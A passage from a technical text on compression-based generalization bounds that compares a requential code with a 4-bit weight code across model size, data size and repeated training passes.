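With a training loss of 2 nats, the upper bound on the loss is about 4.2 nats for the 4-bit code and about 2.7 for the 1-bit code. Below half a bit per weight, the smoothing term √(2C) is the largest term. At half a bit per weight, the code must be about 2.7 times shorter to halve the correction, and this factor approaches four as the code shrinks further.

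Qiu and colleagues compared their requential bound with one based on an idealized 4-bit code that compresses the weights without losing accuracy. On OpenWebText, with 247 million weights and 20 tokens per weight, the requential bound exceeded the loss by 0.26 nats. With the 4-bit code, the first two terms of the bound alone come to about 1.2 nats at the same size, because ln V is 4.6 for a vocabulary of 96 characters.

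They also kept the data fixed at 2 billion tokens and increased only the model size. As the number of weights rose from 1.7 to 247 million, the requential bound on the OpenWebText loss improved from 1.51 to 1.38 nats, and the actual test loss improved with it. The bound from the 4-bit code gets worse as the model grows, and at 247 million weights its term C·ln V alone is 1.56 nats. So for these networks, the requential bound favours the larger model on the same data, which the earlier bounds with a fixed number of bits per weight could not do.

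Another experiment trained on the same 100 million tokens for several passes. The training loss kept falling, but after about one pass the growth in code length outweighed the fall in loss and the bound began to rise, so it predicts gradual overfitting. A 4-bit code cannot capture this effect, because a model has the same number of weights after ten passes as after one.

When the data grew in proportion to the model, the requential code took fewer bits per weight. On both CIFAR-5M and FineWeb, a power law fits the decline for the five largest models. If the decline continued indefinitely, C and the correction would approach zero, provided that τ stayed bounded. Finzi and colleagues drew a similar conclusion in 2025 from the subtraction heuristic, whereas these points come from a valid code. Extending the power law is still an extrapolation. The largest model in the fit has about a billion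 weights, and the smallest models do not follow the power law.
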